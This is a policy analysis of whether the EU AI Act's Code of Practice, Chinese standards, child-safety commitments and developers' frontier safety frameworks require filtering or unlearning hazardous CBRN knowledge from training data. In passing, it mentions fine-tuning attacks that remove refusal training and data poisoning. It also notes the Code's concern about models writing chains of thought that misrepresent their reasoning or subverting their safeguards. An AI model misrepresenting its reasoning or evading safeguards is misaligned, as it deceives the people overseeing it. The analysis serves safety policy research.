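The duty comes from the AI Act, a binding EU law. Under Article 55, companies that put general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" on the market, which the Act calls providers, must assess and mitigate those risks. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could cause widespread harm, for instance to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110. Article 55 doesn't mention filtering, unlearning or any other way of changing a model's knowledge.

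The Code describes one way to meet the duty. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the only one of its three chapters that applies solely to systemic-risk models. The other two cover transparency and copyright. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the text with a statement from the safety and security chapter's chairs and vice-chairs, who assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

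Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, but the Code's objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A company that does not sign has the same duty to mitigate systemic risk and must show in another way that it has done so. Unlike the G7, Seoul and NIST texts, the Code is tied to a legal duty.

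### Who has signed, and what the AI Office has done

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews in August that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Anthropic also signed. xAI said it would sign the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), but it has not signed the other two. Meta refused to sign any of it, and TechInformed noted that no Chinese company had signed. The European Commission's list of full signatories fell from 28 in April 2026 to 21 in September, but no leading developer dropped off it.

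Meta and several Chinese companies have not committed to the Code's wording on safeguards. This matters for data filtering and unlearning because these companies have published some of the most widely used open-weight models. Mistral AI, Google and OpenAI, which also publish open weights, have committed to that wording. The Act still applies to any open-weight model that poses systemic risk and reaches the EU market, whether or not its developer has signed the Code.

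Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers, could not use its enforcement powers until a year later. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

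So far the office seems to prefer dialogue to formal enforcement. In the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials describe "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as their "first tool of choice". They had already held such dialogues for a year and expected to intensify them, keeping the formal powers for cases where dialogue was not enough.

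The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published the day after the powers took effect, mostly announces new institutions. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts had held its first meeting, and the office had appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. The office had also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, which an employee could use to report that a company had described a filter it never ran. The notice puts CBRN incidents first among the large-scale harms that providers must address. It reports no investigation, fine or order against a model provider. If officials have asked a company what it filters, they probably did so in private.

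### What Measure 5.1 asks for

Measure 5.1 of the Code requires signatories to use safeguards that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or attempts to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Signatories must also take into account how they release and distribute the model.

The glossary makes this requirement stricter than it looks. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Including" introduces "the minimum required by the term referred to", so a mitigation that isn't sufficiently robust is not appropriate. The Code adds in a recital that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

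The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus calls data curation a state-of-the-art method for open-weight models. An official could cite these texts together to argue that a provider about to publish its weights should have filtered its data. The provider could reply that "often" does not mean always, and that another recital gives credit to companies that achieve equal or better safety by other means. Both arguments are reasonable, and the Code doesn't settle which is right.

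The Code follows this rule with eight examples of safety mitigations. The first is "filtering and cleaning training data", including data that could give a model "undesirable" propensities, such as producing chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) that misrepresent how it reached its answer. This example does not mention weapons knowledge.

The Code's only stated example of filtering concerns a model's honesty about its reasoning, which is a different problem from its knowledge of virology. The example is therefore an odd one if the aim is to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model. Elsewhere, the Code separates a model's propensities (what it tends to do) from its capabilities (what it can do), and it lists CBRN abilities under capabilities.

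The Code's illustration doesn't limit what counts as filtering, though. All eight examples of mitigations are ways to meet the duty to make systemic risks acceptable, and CBRN attacks are one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Filtering out weapons protocols would therefore clearly count as a listed mitigation. The passage passes the test for curation because the surrounding text ties it to hazardous knowledge, although this is only apparent from the cross-references. On the scale of wording, the Code's mention of filtering ranks as an example.

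The Code gives filtering as an optional example of a safety measure, but summaries don't always make this clear. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) accurately says that appropriate mitigation "can include" filtering and cleaning training data. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* makes filtering sound compulsory by saying that safety measures "must be integrated throughout the model's lifecycle, including filtering".

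The safety chapter's other mentions of training data have different purposes. Signatories might review their data for signs of poisoning (deliberate corruption by an outsider), and they must check it for tampering as part of their security measures. The National Academies recommended filtering for the same reason. Neither check would find an accurate but dangerous laboratory protocol.

### Could unlearning fit the list?

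Unlearning could fit under two of the eight examples. One is changing a model's behaviour, "such as fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests or provide unhelpful responses". Unlearning usually uses fine-tuning, and an unlearned model gives unhelpful responses about the forgotten topic. Bogen and colleagues would probably think this category fits, since they regard most unlearning of generative models as suppression of outputs. But it groups unlearning with refusal training, as the UK government did in 2023.

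The last example is "other emerging safety mitigations", which the Code illustrates with methods for making chains of thought transparent and for stopping a model from subverting its other safeguards. A company could reasonably count unlearning as an emerging mitigation, but the category is broad enough to include almost any new technique.

The remaining examples are a worse fit. One covers techniques that give high-assurance, quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, which current unlearning methods are far from providing.

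A signatory may therefore use unlearning, but must show that the method is robust enough for the way it releases the model. This may be possible for a hosted model. However, Measure 5.1 also mentions fine-tuning attacks, against which unlearning has performed worst.

One recital comes closer to the idea of removal than anything in the list. It encourages methods that address particular risks while keeping useful abilities, for example "mitigating biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". The drafters acknowledge that such precision takes more technical effort. Narrow filtering, narrow unlearning, and a classifier that can distinguish a vaccine researcher's question from an attacker's all match this description, and the drafters don't state a preference among them. The recital does suggest that the drafters would have had mixed feelings about the strictest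 filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which removed every document that its blocklist caught.

### How the drafts changed

The drafters published three drafts before the final Code. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates them to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025.

*EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models*, by the law firm RPC, summarises the safety mitigations in the Code's first draft as behavioural modifications to a model, safeguards for deployment, and other safety tools. Unlearning would fit the first group, but filtering has no obvious place except in the last.

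After some respondents asked which mitigations the drafters had in mind, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six that signatories were "encouraged to consider", starting with filtering. Bengio chaired both the working group on technical mitigation and the *International AI Safety Report*, whose January 2025 edition did not include filtering in its section on training safer models. The Code's drafters thus suggested filtering to companies before the scientific report had assessed it.

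The drafters said they only suggested specific mitigations because the field had few established solutions and a fixed set might become outdated "or worse, actively counterproductive". They preferred to commit companies to an outcome, with mitigations proportionate to the risk.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | First of six mitigations that signatories are "encouraged to consider" | First of eight examples, now illustrated by undesirable propensities |
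| Unlearning | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Changing behaviour | Fine-tuning a model to refuse | Fine-tuning a model to refuse or to give unhelpful responses |
| Resistance to attack | Not part of the commitment on safety mitigations | Mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" |
| Timing | Mitigations may apply at a risk tier or keep a model from reaching it | Frameworks describe mitigations needed "once each systemic risk tier is reached" |

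The Code now lists filtering as an example instead of encouraging developers to consider it. This wording is slightly weaker, but the duty around it became more demanding. For an open-weight model, the new robustness test probably gives developers more reason to filter than the old encouragement did.

The change in timing, by contrast, was less favorable to filtering. In the second draft, signatories could plan mitigations "to prevent a model from reaching a risk tier", meaning a level of danger usually defined by what a model can do. Data filtering serves that purpose. The final Code still expects mitigation throughout a model's life, but its instructions for safety frameworks no longer include that phrase. A company following them would naturally plan which safeguards to add to a dangerous model, and might never consider how to avoid training one.

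Parts of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) are relevant to data filtering and unlearning. Signatories would start assessing and mitigating systemic risks while a model was still in development. The draft also says that commitments might need adapting to the tools providers have "where model weights are freely released". The final Code's phrase about a model's release and distribution strategy reflects the same concern. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, commented in *EU AI Act* that it welcomed the third draft's attention to how training data shapes risk, but in the context of gathering information about risks rather than reducing them.

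### A company wants to publish a dangerous model's weights

Suppose a signatory plans to publish a model's weights. Testing shows that the model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. The signatory trained the model to refuse such requests but did not filter the training data.

Measure 4.1 requires the company to define its own measurable risk tiers for CBRN, based on capabilities, and to justify them in its safety framework. If this model has reached a tier that the framework treats as unacceptable without strong safeguards, the company must leave a safety margin for "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" when it decides whether its safeguards are strong enough.

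The Code's testing rules make it hard to rely on refusals as evidence that a model is safe. Evaluators must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors", which means trying as hard as a plausible attacker would to get dangerous help from the model, including by fine-tuning it. They would train the refusals away and measure the capabilities that remained. A model trained on filtered data would do better in such a test, though perhaps not perfectly. If a plausible attacker could collect virology papers and train the model on them, the evaluators should try that too. Executive Order 14110 had no measure of how "easily" someone could modify a model, but the Code supplies a rough one.

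Measure 4.2 then allows the company to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company can hold the model back or restrict access, add mitigations, and assess the risk again. The measure also mentions withdrawing or recalling a model, but this doesn't help once people have downloaded it.

If the company still wants to release the model openly, it needs mitigations that satisfy Measure 5.1. Most of the examples in that measure work only if the developer keeps control of the model.

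| Example in Measure 5.1 | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Works until someone trains the model on the missing material |
| Monitoring inputs and outputs | Users can run the model without it |
| Changing behaviour, such as refusal training | Users can often fine-tune the change away |
| Staging access | Ends with the release |
| Tools that help others reduce the risk | May help, but leave the model as it is |
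| High-assurance quantitative guarantees | Would help if anyone could give one for weapons knowledge |
| Safe ecosystems for AI agents | Have little to do with what a model knows |
| Other emerging mitigations | Depends on the method; fine-tuning often reverses unlearning |

The robustness test therefore gives this company a reason to filter, because it rules out most of the alternatives. It gives the company at least as strong a reason not to publish the weights. A company that offered the model only through its own servers could rely on classifiers, refusals and identity checks, and might satisfy Measure 5.1 without filtering the training data.

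The strength of this push depends on the word "sufficiently", which the Code doesn't define. The Code doesn't specify how many examples, how much money or how many weeks of fine-tuning a mitigation should withstand. It is more exact about the security of unreleased weights, where the glossary describes outside attackers as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It has no similar description of someone who downloads a model and retrains it. If the AI Office assumed an equally well-funded group, filtering would probably fail the test as well, since Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning defeats any safeguard. No model in this tier could then be released openly. If it assumed a hobbyist with one graphics card and a weekend, a good unlearning method might conceivably pass.

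The company also discovered the problem only after training the model, and filtering would mean training a new one. Signatories get some earlier warning because the Code requires them to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They must also act when they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. A company that had forecast this result would find it awkward to explain why it never considered filtering. The company will most likely host this model and, if it still wants to publish weights, filter the data for the next one.

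Measure 7.3 requires the company to send the AI Office a report that describes all the safety mitigations it used, explains how they fulfil Measure 5.1, and states their limitations. The report does not have to discuss mitigations the company decided against, such as filtering. But it would have to explain how refusal training withstands fine-tuning by anyone with a copy of the weights, which seems difficult to do honestly.

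The Code offers lighter procedures, such as an exemption from outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. These mostly don't reward filtering, because to qualify a model must score no higher than the older one on general capabilities as well as on dangerous ones, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. A new model that was much better at everything except virology would fail the general capabilities requirement, even if filtering had made it safer than its predecessor on dangerous capabilities.

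### A filtered model has no unfiltered twin

The Code relies on comparing a model with and without its safeguards. In its report to the AI Office, a company must give both the risk with mitigations in place and the risk from the model "fully elicited", meaning after testers have drawn out the most it can do. Evaluators should also have access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as the helpful-only model version, if it exists". A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse them.

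A developer can easily make a version of its model without refusal training, or already has one. The same is true of unlearning, because the developer can keep a copy of the weights from before. Filtering leaves no earlier copy, because the company never trained a model on the excluded material. Producing an unfiltered version would require paying for a second pretraining run, and the resulting model would be more dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues could compare filtered and unfiltered models because they trained both for research. A company whose largest training run takes months is unlikely to repeat it for a report.

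A company could use several imperfect substitutes. It could fine-tune the filtered model on the missing material, which measures how easily an attacker can restore the knowledge but not how much the filter kept out. It could train a pair of small models and assume that the difference between them holds at full size. It could compare the new model with its last unfiltered one, although many other things will also have changed. The Code also allows for giving "relevant training data" to evaluators, who could search it for hazardous documents that the filter missed. This seems the most practical check, and it doesn't require a second model.

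For a single release, the lack of an otherwise identical unfiltered model for comparison may not matter much. The company has to show that the risk from this model is acceptable, and a low score after determined attempts at fine-tuning is good evidence of that, whether or not filtering is the reason. The comparison matters more to a regulator deciding whether to expect every company to filter, because reports from companies that filter won't show what would have happened without filtering.

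Reading such reports also takes specialists. After finishing the Code, Zacherl and the other chairs and vice-chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They warned that staff were so pressed by deadlines that watching the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job".

### What the paperwork reveals about filtering

The Code's transparency chapter has a Model Documentation Form, which signatories can use to record the technical information that the Act requires. Annex XI of the Act, one of the provisions behind the form, covers the methods a provider used to curate its training data, such as cleaning and filtering. Providers are legally required to document any filtering they do, but this provision doesn't require them to filter. The duty isn't specific to hazardous knowledge, so a company that had removed only spam and duplicates could comply by describing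 that work.

The public will not normally see the answers; signatories are only "encouraged to consider" publishing any of them. The AI Office can request items from the form when it needs them for supervision, and must state a legal basis and a purpose. Companies that build products on the model receive only the parts meant for them. The exemption for free and open-source models does not apply to those with systemic risk, so the company in the example would have to keep this documentation too.

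The report to the AI Office should contain more detail, because it has to cover the model's training data, and how this differs from the data behind the company's other models, as well as the safeguards. On any fair reading, a company that had started filtering out virology would have to disclose that. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary, and the company can omit details that are commercially sensitive or that would weaken a safeguard. The second exception is reasonable, since someone could use a precise account of what a filter excludes to put that material back.

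Under the AI Act, all providers of general-purpose models must also publish what the European Commission describes as a "sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train their models". The Commission supplies a template. Because the summary covers only what went into the model, a reader who saw a long entry for scientific papers could not tell whether the company had first removed a few thousand that it was concerned about.

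## Which rules already require material to be kept out of training data?

The firmest rules on training data concern images of child sexual abuse and, in China, political content. Chinese standards limit how much illegal content a data source may contain, and companies that run public chatbots must undergo a security assessment that uses those standards. In countries where possessing abuse images is a crime, a developer cannot lawfully keep them in a dataset. China has also recommended that developers exclude data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but only in a document with no legal force.

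### China regulates training data through public services

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service. A laboratory that only publishes a model's weights might therefore be exempt, though China's best-known open-weight developers also run public chatbots.

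Article 4 prohibits content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, advocacy of terrorism, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, handle personal information legally, and take steps to "increase the truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity of training data". Article 7 doesn't mention weapons, and it doesn't directly order providers to remove the content that Article 4 prohibits.

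Article 14 applies once a service is running. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem with measures such as "model optimization training", and report it to the authorities. That term could mean refusal training or unlearning. The Chinese regulators did not distinguish between the two, and neither did the UK government in 2023.

According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), the April 2023 draft held providers responsible for the legitimacy of their data sources and allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $13,920). Regulators dropped both provisions but kept the power to make a provider explain where its training data came from, and to suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation. Penalties under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, still apply.

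Article 17 matters most for filtering, although it doesn't mention filtering. It requires a security assessment of any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and technical standards set out what the provider should be able to show.

### A limit of 5% for each source

In October 2023 TC260, a committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, proposed that providers blacklist any source with more than 5% illegal or inappropriate content, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. The finished document was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as setting a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment.

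The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) then turned it into a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended, not mandatory. But its stated purpose is to support the registration and testing of public AI services, so a company that ignores it may struggle to get its service approved. Like the EU Code, the standard has force because it is tied to a legal duty.

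| Stage | What the provider or assessor checks | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before collecting from a source | A random sample of its content | Reject the source if more than 5% is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| After collecting | Another random sample from each source | Do not train on the source if more than 5% is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Before training | All the data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks | Remove the illegal and "unhealthy" information |
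| Manual assessment | At least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% must pass |
| Automated assessment | At least 10% of each type of data | At least 98% must pass |

SAMR requires that "all training data shall be filtered before being used for training". None of the American, European or international texts on hazardous knowledge is worded as firmly.

The rule covers 29 risks in four groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, and violations of other people's rights. The standard's reference method calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the first group. Providers should update the list every week.

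A companion standard, SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), tells providers to build separate keyword lists and classifiers for each language. This addresses the problem of multilingual data that Bengio and colleagues raised. The standard is also stricter about fine-tuning data, which must contain no known safety risks after filtering.

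Percentage thresholds like these suit content that is fairly common and harmful mainly in large amounts, but they would work badly for hazardous knowledge. If one document in 100,000 were a detailed protocol for growing a dangerous virus, a training set of 400 million documents would contain 4,000 such protocols, yet a random sample of 4,000 documents would miss all of them about 96% of the time. Even if the assessors found one, the dataset would pass, because up to 4% of the manual sample can fail.

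The limit for each source could also remove too much. If 6% of the papers in a virology archive counted as hazardous, a provider would have to exclude the whole archive. But the provider could keep a web crawl containing many more such papers, because an entire open-source dataset can count as one source.

The standard's full list of 31 risks, including two for specialised services, does not mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A terrorist manual would probably count as promoting terrorism, and a catch-all category covers other content that the law prohibits. An ordinary paper on how a virus spreads between mammals fits neither category. Unlike the EU Code, the standard mentions machine unlearning, but only as a way to deal with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

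It is uncertain how strictly officials apply these rules. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated SAMR's standard, says it is "unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures" are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

### China recommends excluding weapons data

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, released on 9 September 2024, says developers should select training data strictly to "ensure exclusion of sensitive data in high-risk fields", and gives nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles as examples of those fields.

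TC260's "ensure exclusion" is stronger than the UK government's "where appropriate" or NIST's list of options to consider. But TC260 weakened the requirement by leaving "sensitive data" undefined. The term could cover only weapon designs and state secrets, or it could also cover much of microbiology.

A table at the end of the framework, which matches each risk with countermeasures, suggests that protecting secrets was at least part of the reason for excluding weapons data. It lists the exclusion as a countermeasure to improper training content and data leaks. For the misuse of dual-use technology, which includes AI helping non-experts make weapons, it instead lists limiting services and tracing how people use them. In 2024, TC260 may therefore have worried as much about a model leaking sensitive information as about a model teaching someone to make a weapon.

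Version 2.0 appeared on 15 September 2025 with almost the same operative wording. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes it as "ensure exclusion of sensitive [training] data in high-risk fields", followed by the same examples. The paper describes the exclusion as a countermeasure to terrorists acquiring weapons knowledge through AI, a link missing from the earlier table.

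The new version of the framework gives more attention to the danger. According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), it acknowledges that the broad datasets used to train AI models may include basic knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warns about systems that can look up information while answering. Excluding data from training does not prevent such lookups, so the recommendation covers only part of the risk the framework describes.

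Version 2.0 also warns that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It proposes assessing more carefully how security flaws spread from one model to others, a countermeasure Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. The drafters apparently did not connect open release with excluding weapons data, and the UK government had not done so in 2023 either.

Neither version is law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first as "not a new hard law", and Sheehan and Singer call the second "not a binding regulatory document". On the two scales, both versions recommend filtering in an informational document, as the UK government's paper did.

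The recommendation to exclude weapons data may become binding. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn this kind of guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States would, and standards on labelling AI-generated content took effect within about a year of the first framework. Neither of the data standards that SAMR issued in April 2025 includes the weapons data exclusion. This is only weak evidence that China is reluctant to make it binding, because drafts of the main standard, with its 31 risks, were circulating before the framework existed.

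### Companies promised to remove abuse images, and some nude images

In April 2024, ten companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, agreed to Safety by Design principles developed by the child-protection nonprofit Thorn and the group All Tech Is Human (Thorn, 2024). Under the principles, developers should "detect and remove CSAM and CSEM" (child sexual abuse and exploitation material) from their training data and report confirmed abuse material to the authorities. They should also avoid, or take measures against, data with a known risk of containing such material.

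The clause on removal has no "where appropriate". Meta (2024) supplied its own, committing to the principles "to be applied as appropriate".

The principles go beyond illegal images. A model that has learned from adult pornography and from innocent pictures of children may combine the two and produce abuse imagery that was never in its data. Companies therefore agreed to address the risk of having both in the training data for image, video and audio generators. Barez and colleagues raise the same difficulty about unlearning. For images, at least, developers have a practical remedy, which is to keep the two kinds of picture out of the same training set.

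The White House (2024) announced further voluntary commitments on 12 September 2024. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to source their data responsibly and to safeguard it from image-based sexual abuse, which includes intimate pictures of adults shared without consent. All except Common Crawl, a nonprofit that supplies web data to developers, also committed to removing nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model".

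That condition leaves each company a lot of discretion. A company could decide that a public image generator doesn't need nudity in its training data but a medical model does. Engadget's *White House gets voluntary commitments from AI companies to curb deepfake porn* noted that there were no consequences for breaking the promise, and that Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta were not among the companies that made it.

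*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collects the companies' own accounts of their first year under the April principles. Thorn did not audit these accounts. Google reported using hash-matching, which compares each file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and classifiers that can catch new ones. In 2025 it found and reported several instances of abuse material while preparing training datasets. Mistral AI removes all nudity from its image data so that its staff don't have to examine the pictures.

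Other companies had made less progress. Anthropic, which had not trained or released any image generators in that period, was still setting up hash-matching. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, used software to separate sexual content from pictures of children. It said its sexual-content detectors were around 95% accurate and its age-estimation tools generally less so. Even with images, then, filtering is less reliable when it requires judging what a file shows than when it matches known files.

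### Criminal law goes further than the promises

Creating or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in the UK regardless of intent, as the law firm CMS's *UK proposes new law to combat AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* (2025) explains. Such a law doesn't need to mention AI to apply to training data, because a developer whose data contains the images possesses them. The developer therefore has to keep them out or delete them, even though the law doesn't mention filtering.

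A ban on possessing abuse images also makes it harder to check training data and models for them. O'Brien and colleagues could collect and label examples to train their biology classifier, but a company can't freely collect abuse images to train one, or prompt a model to see whether it will produce them. In late 2025 the UK government announced legislation to let AI developers and designated child-protection organisations test whether models can produce such images. The proposal, as CMS describes it, covers models but not their training data.

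American legislators have tried to make it less risky for companies to search their training data. Senator John Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) presents a bill that "would encourage" developers to identify, remove and report known abuse material in their datasets. The bill would not require them to search, even though nobody defends this material. According to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), NIST would write a voluntary framework within a year, and companies that followed it would gain conditional immunity from civil lawsuits. Immunity makes sense because a company that searches its data may find evidence against itself. The congress.wiki page lists no progress after the bill's introduction on 22 July 2025.

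### Why exclusion hardened here first

Images of child abuse are an unusually easy case for filtering. Possessing them is already illegal, so a developer doesn't need to weigh their value. Software can check each file for known images, and a model loses nothing useful without them. Each copy also harms the child it shows, which is reason enough to delete it even if deletion doesn't affect the model.

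Hazardous biology differs in all these respects. Most of it is lawful, published science that vaccine researchers need. A paper may be dangerous only when combined with others, so a reviewer can't always judge it on its own. The only reason to keep this material out of training data is to change what the model can do, so a government needs evidence that exclusion works before it can justify a rule.

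Nude images of adults fall between the two. Software can recognise them fairly well, but they are usually lawful and sometimes useful. The companies attached conditions to their promise to remove them, and so worded it more softly than their promise on illegal material, as this explanation would lead us to expect.

| Text | Material | Strength of wording on exclusion | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese data standards, 2025 | Illegal and "unhealthy" content | Required | Tied to a legal duty |
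| Chinese framework, 2024 and 2025 | Sensitive data on weapons | Recommended | Informational |
| Safety by Design principles, 2024 | Child sexual abuse material | Required | Voluntary |
| White House commitments, 2024 | Nude images | Closer to recommended than required, given the conditions | Voluntary |
| UK possession law | Child sexual abuse material | Silent on filtering, but bans the material | Binding |

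China fits the explanation to the extent that its limits, samples and pass marks are all in standards that mostly concern content Chinese law already prohibits or restricts. TC260 also recommended excluding weapons data, which had not been made illegal and which no one had worked out how to recognise, but it did not require this.

China's standard fits this pattern less well because some of the material it covers is hard to recognize. No database of fingerprints exists for content that harms "the national image", one of the 29 risks, and two careful readers could easily disagree about whether an article does so. SAMR set numerical limits anyway and allowed some error. Controlling politically sensitive content has been the main purpose of China's binding AI rules, according to Sheehan and Singer, and that priority was evidently strong enough for regulators to act even though the categories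 were vague. A government equally worried about biological weapons could also write a sampling rule for virology papers, accept that the filter would make mistakes, and improve it later.

The bigger obstacle is probably that such a filter would remove valuable material. A chatbot trained on little political dissent can still write software and summarise medical research, so its developer loses few customers, but one trained on little virology is less useful to a drug company. SAMR has providers test their models with at least 500 questions that the models should not refuse, which guards against excessive caution in answers. It has no similar test for how much lawful material a filter deletes, which would be one of the most important checks for a biology filter.

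TC260 has so far avoided this problem by leaving "sensitive data" undefined. A developer can therefore claim to have followed the framework whether it deletes only weapon designs or every paper on dangerous viruses.

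## Do AI developers promise to remove hazardous knowledge?

AI developers rarely promise to remove hazardous knowledge from their models. In their frontier safety frameworks, they mostly promise to monitor how people use a dangerous model, control who gets access to it and train it to refuse harmful requests. Several report filtering their training data, but usually too briefly for outsiders to judge what the filter removed.

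A promise to filter training data applies to a company's future models, so critics can later check whether the company kept it. A disclosure describes one finished model, so a company can filter the data for one release and not the next without breaking any commitment. Disclosures are still better evidence of what developers do, because companies may not keep their promises and may use measures they never promised.

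### Frameworks start with a model that is already dangerous

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by an industry body of frontier model developers called the Frontier Model Forum, describes how these frameworks usually work. The developer tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with CBRN weapons. If it has, the developer applies safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

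Filtering doesn't fit naturally into this sequence, because it is meant to keep a model from reaching the threshold at all. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats the risk from a model below all its thresholds as acceptable. A developer that filtered well enough might therefore avoid having to prove that its other safeguards work, which gives it an incentive to filter but doesn't commit it to doing so.

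The table shows the safeguards that twelve companies list for dangerous models. The entries for Google DeepMind and Anthropic come from their 2026 frameworks. Anthropic's is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The other entries come from passages that METR collected in December 2025.

| Company | Safeguards listed | Filtering or unlearning in the list? | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
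| Amazon | Data review, alignment training, moderation of inputs and outputs, resistance to customers' fine-tuning | Filtering: "identify and redact data that could give rise to unsafe behaviors" | At a critical capability threshold |
| Anthropic | Classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties | No | When a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons |
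| Google DeepMind | "Safety post-training", monitoring, user verification, jailbreak patching | No | At a tracked or critical capability level |
| OpenAI | Chosen for each route to harm, with a measure of how well each works | Left to guidelines for each class of risk | Before deployment at "High", and during development at "Critical" |
| Microsoft | "Harm refusal", monitoring, phased release | No | At high or critical risk |
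| Meta | "Implement mitigations to reduce risk to moderate levels" | No measure specified | At high or critical risk |
| xAI | Layers of safeguards that detect and block abuse | No | Before deployment, with a limit on how many restricted questions a model answers |
| Magic | Refusal training and output monitoring | No | When tests for its listed threats are triggered |
| G42 | Defences against jailbreaks, stronger at each level | No measure specified | At rising capability levels |
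| NVIDIA | Limits on fine-tuning in its own software | No | No capability threshold |
| Cohere | Blocklists, classifiers and human review of outputs | Not at the deployment stage | No capability threshold |
| Naver | "Appropriate guardrails" | No measure specified | After a risk evaluation |

METR quotes selected passages, so the table is better evidence of what companies emphasise than of everything they have written. A company may mention training data elsewhere in its framework. For example, Cohere arranges its safeguards by stage of development, and METR quotes only the deployment stage. OpenAI has separate guidelines for each class of risk, which could include filtering or unlearning.

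Amazon comes closest to promising to filter. It describes a "rigorous data review process" at various stages of training, and its thresholds include CBRN weapons, which loosely connects the review to hazardous knowledge. But "unsafe behaviors" could mean insults or deception, and a company could redact examples of both while keeping virology papers in its training data. Amazon also presents the review as one of its "current safety mitigations", so its voluntary document promises suitable safeguards and gives filtering only as an example.

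The timing is also odd, because Amazon says it will apply its safety measures after finding that a model has crossed a threshold. It says the measures are meant to prevent people from drawing out the "observed" capabilities. Reviewing the pretraining data at that point would help only the next model, although Amazon could still keep hazardous material out of later fine-tuning.

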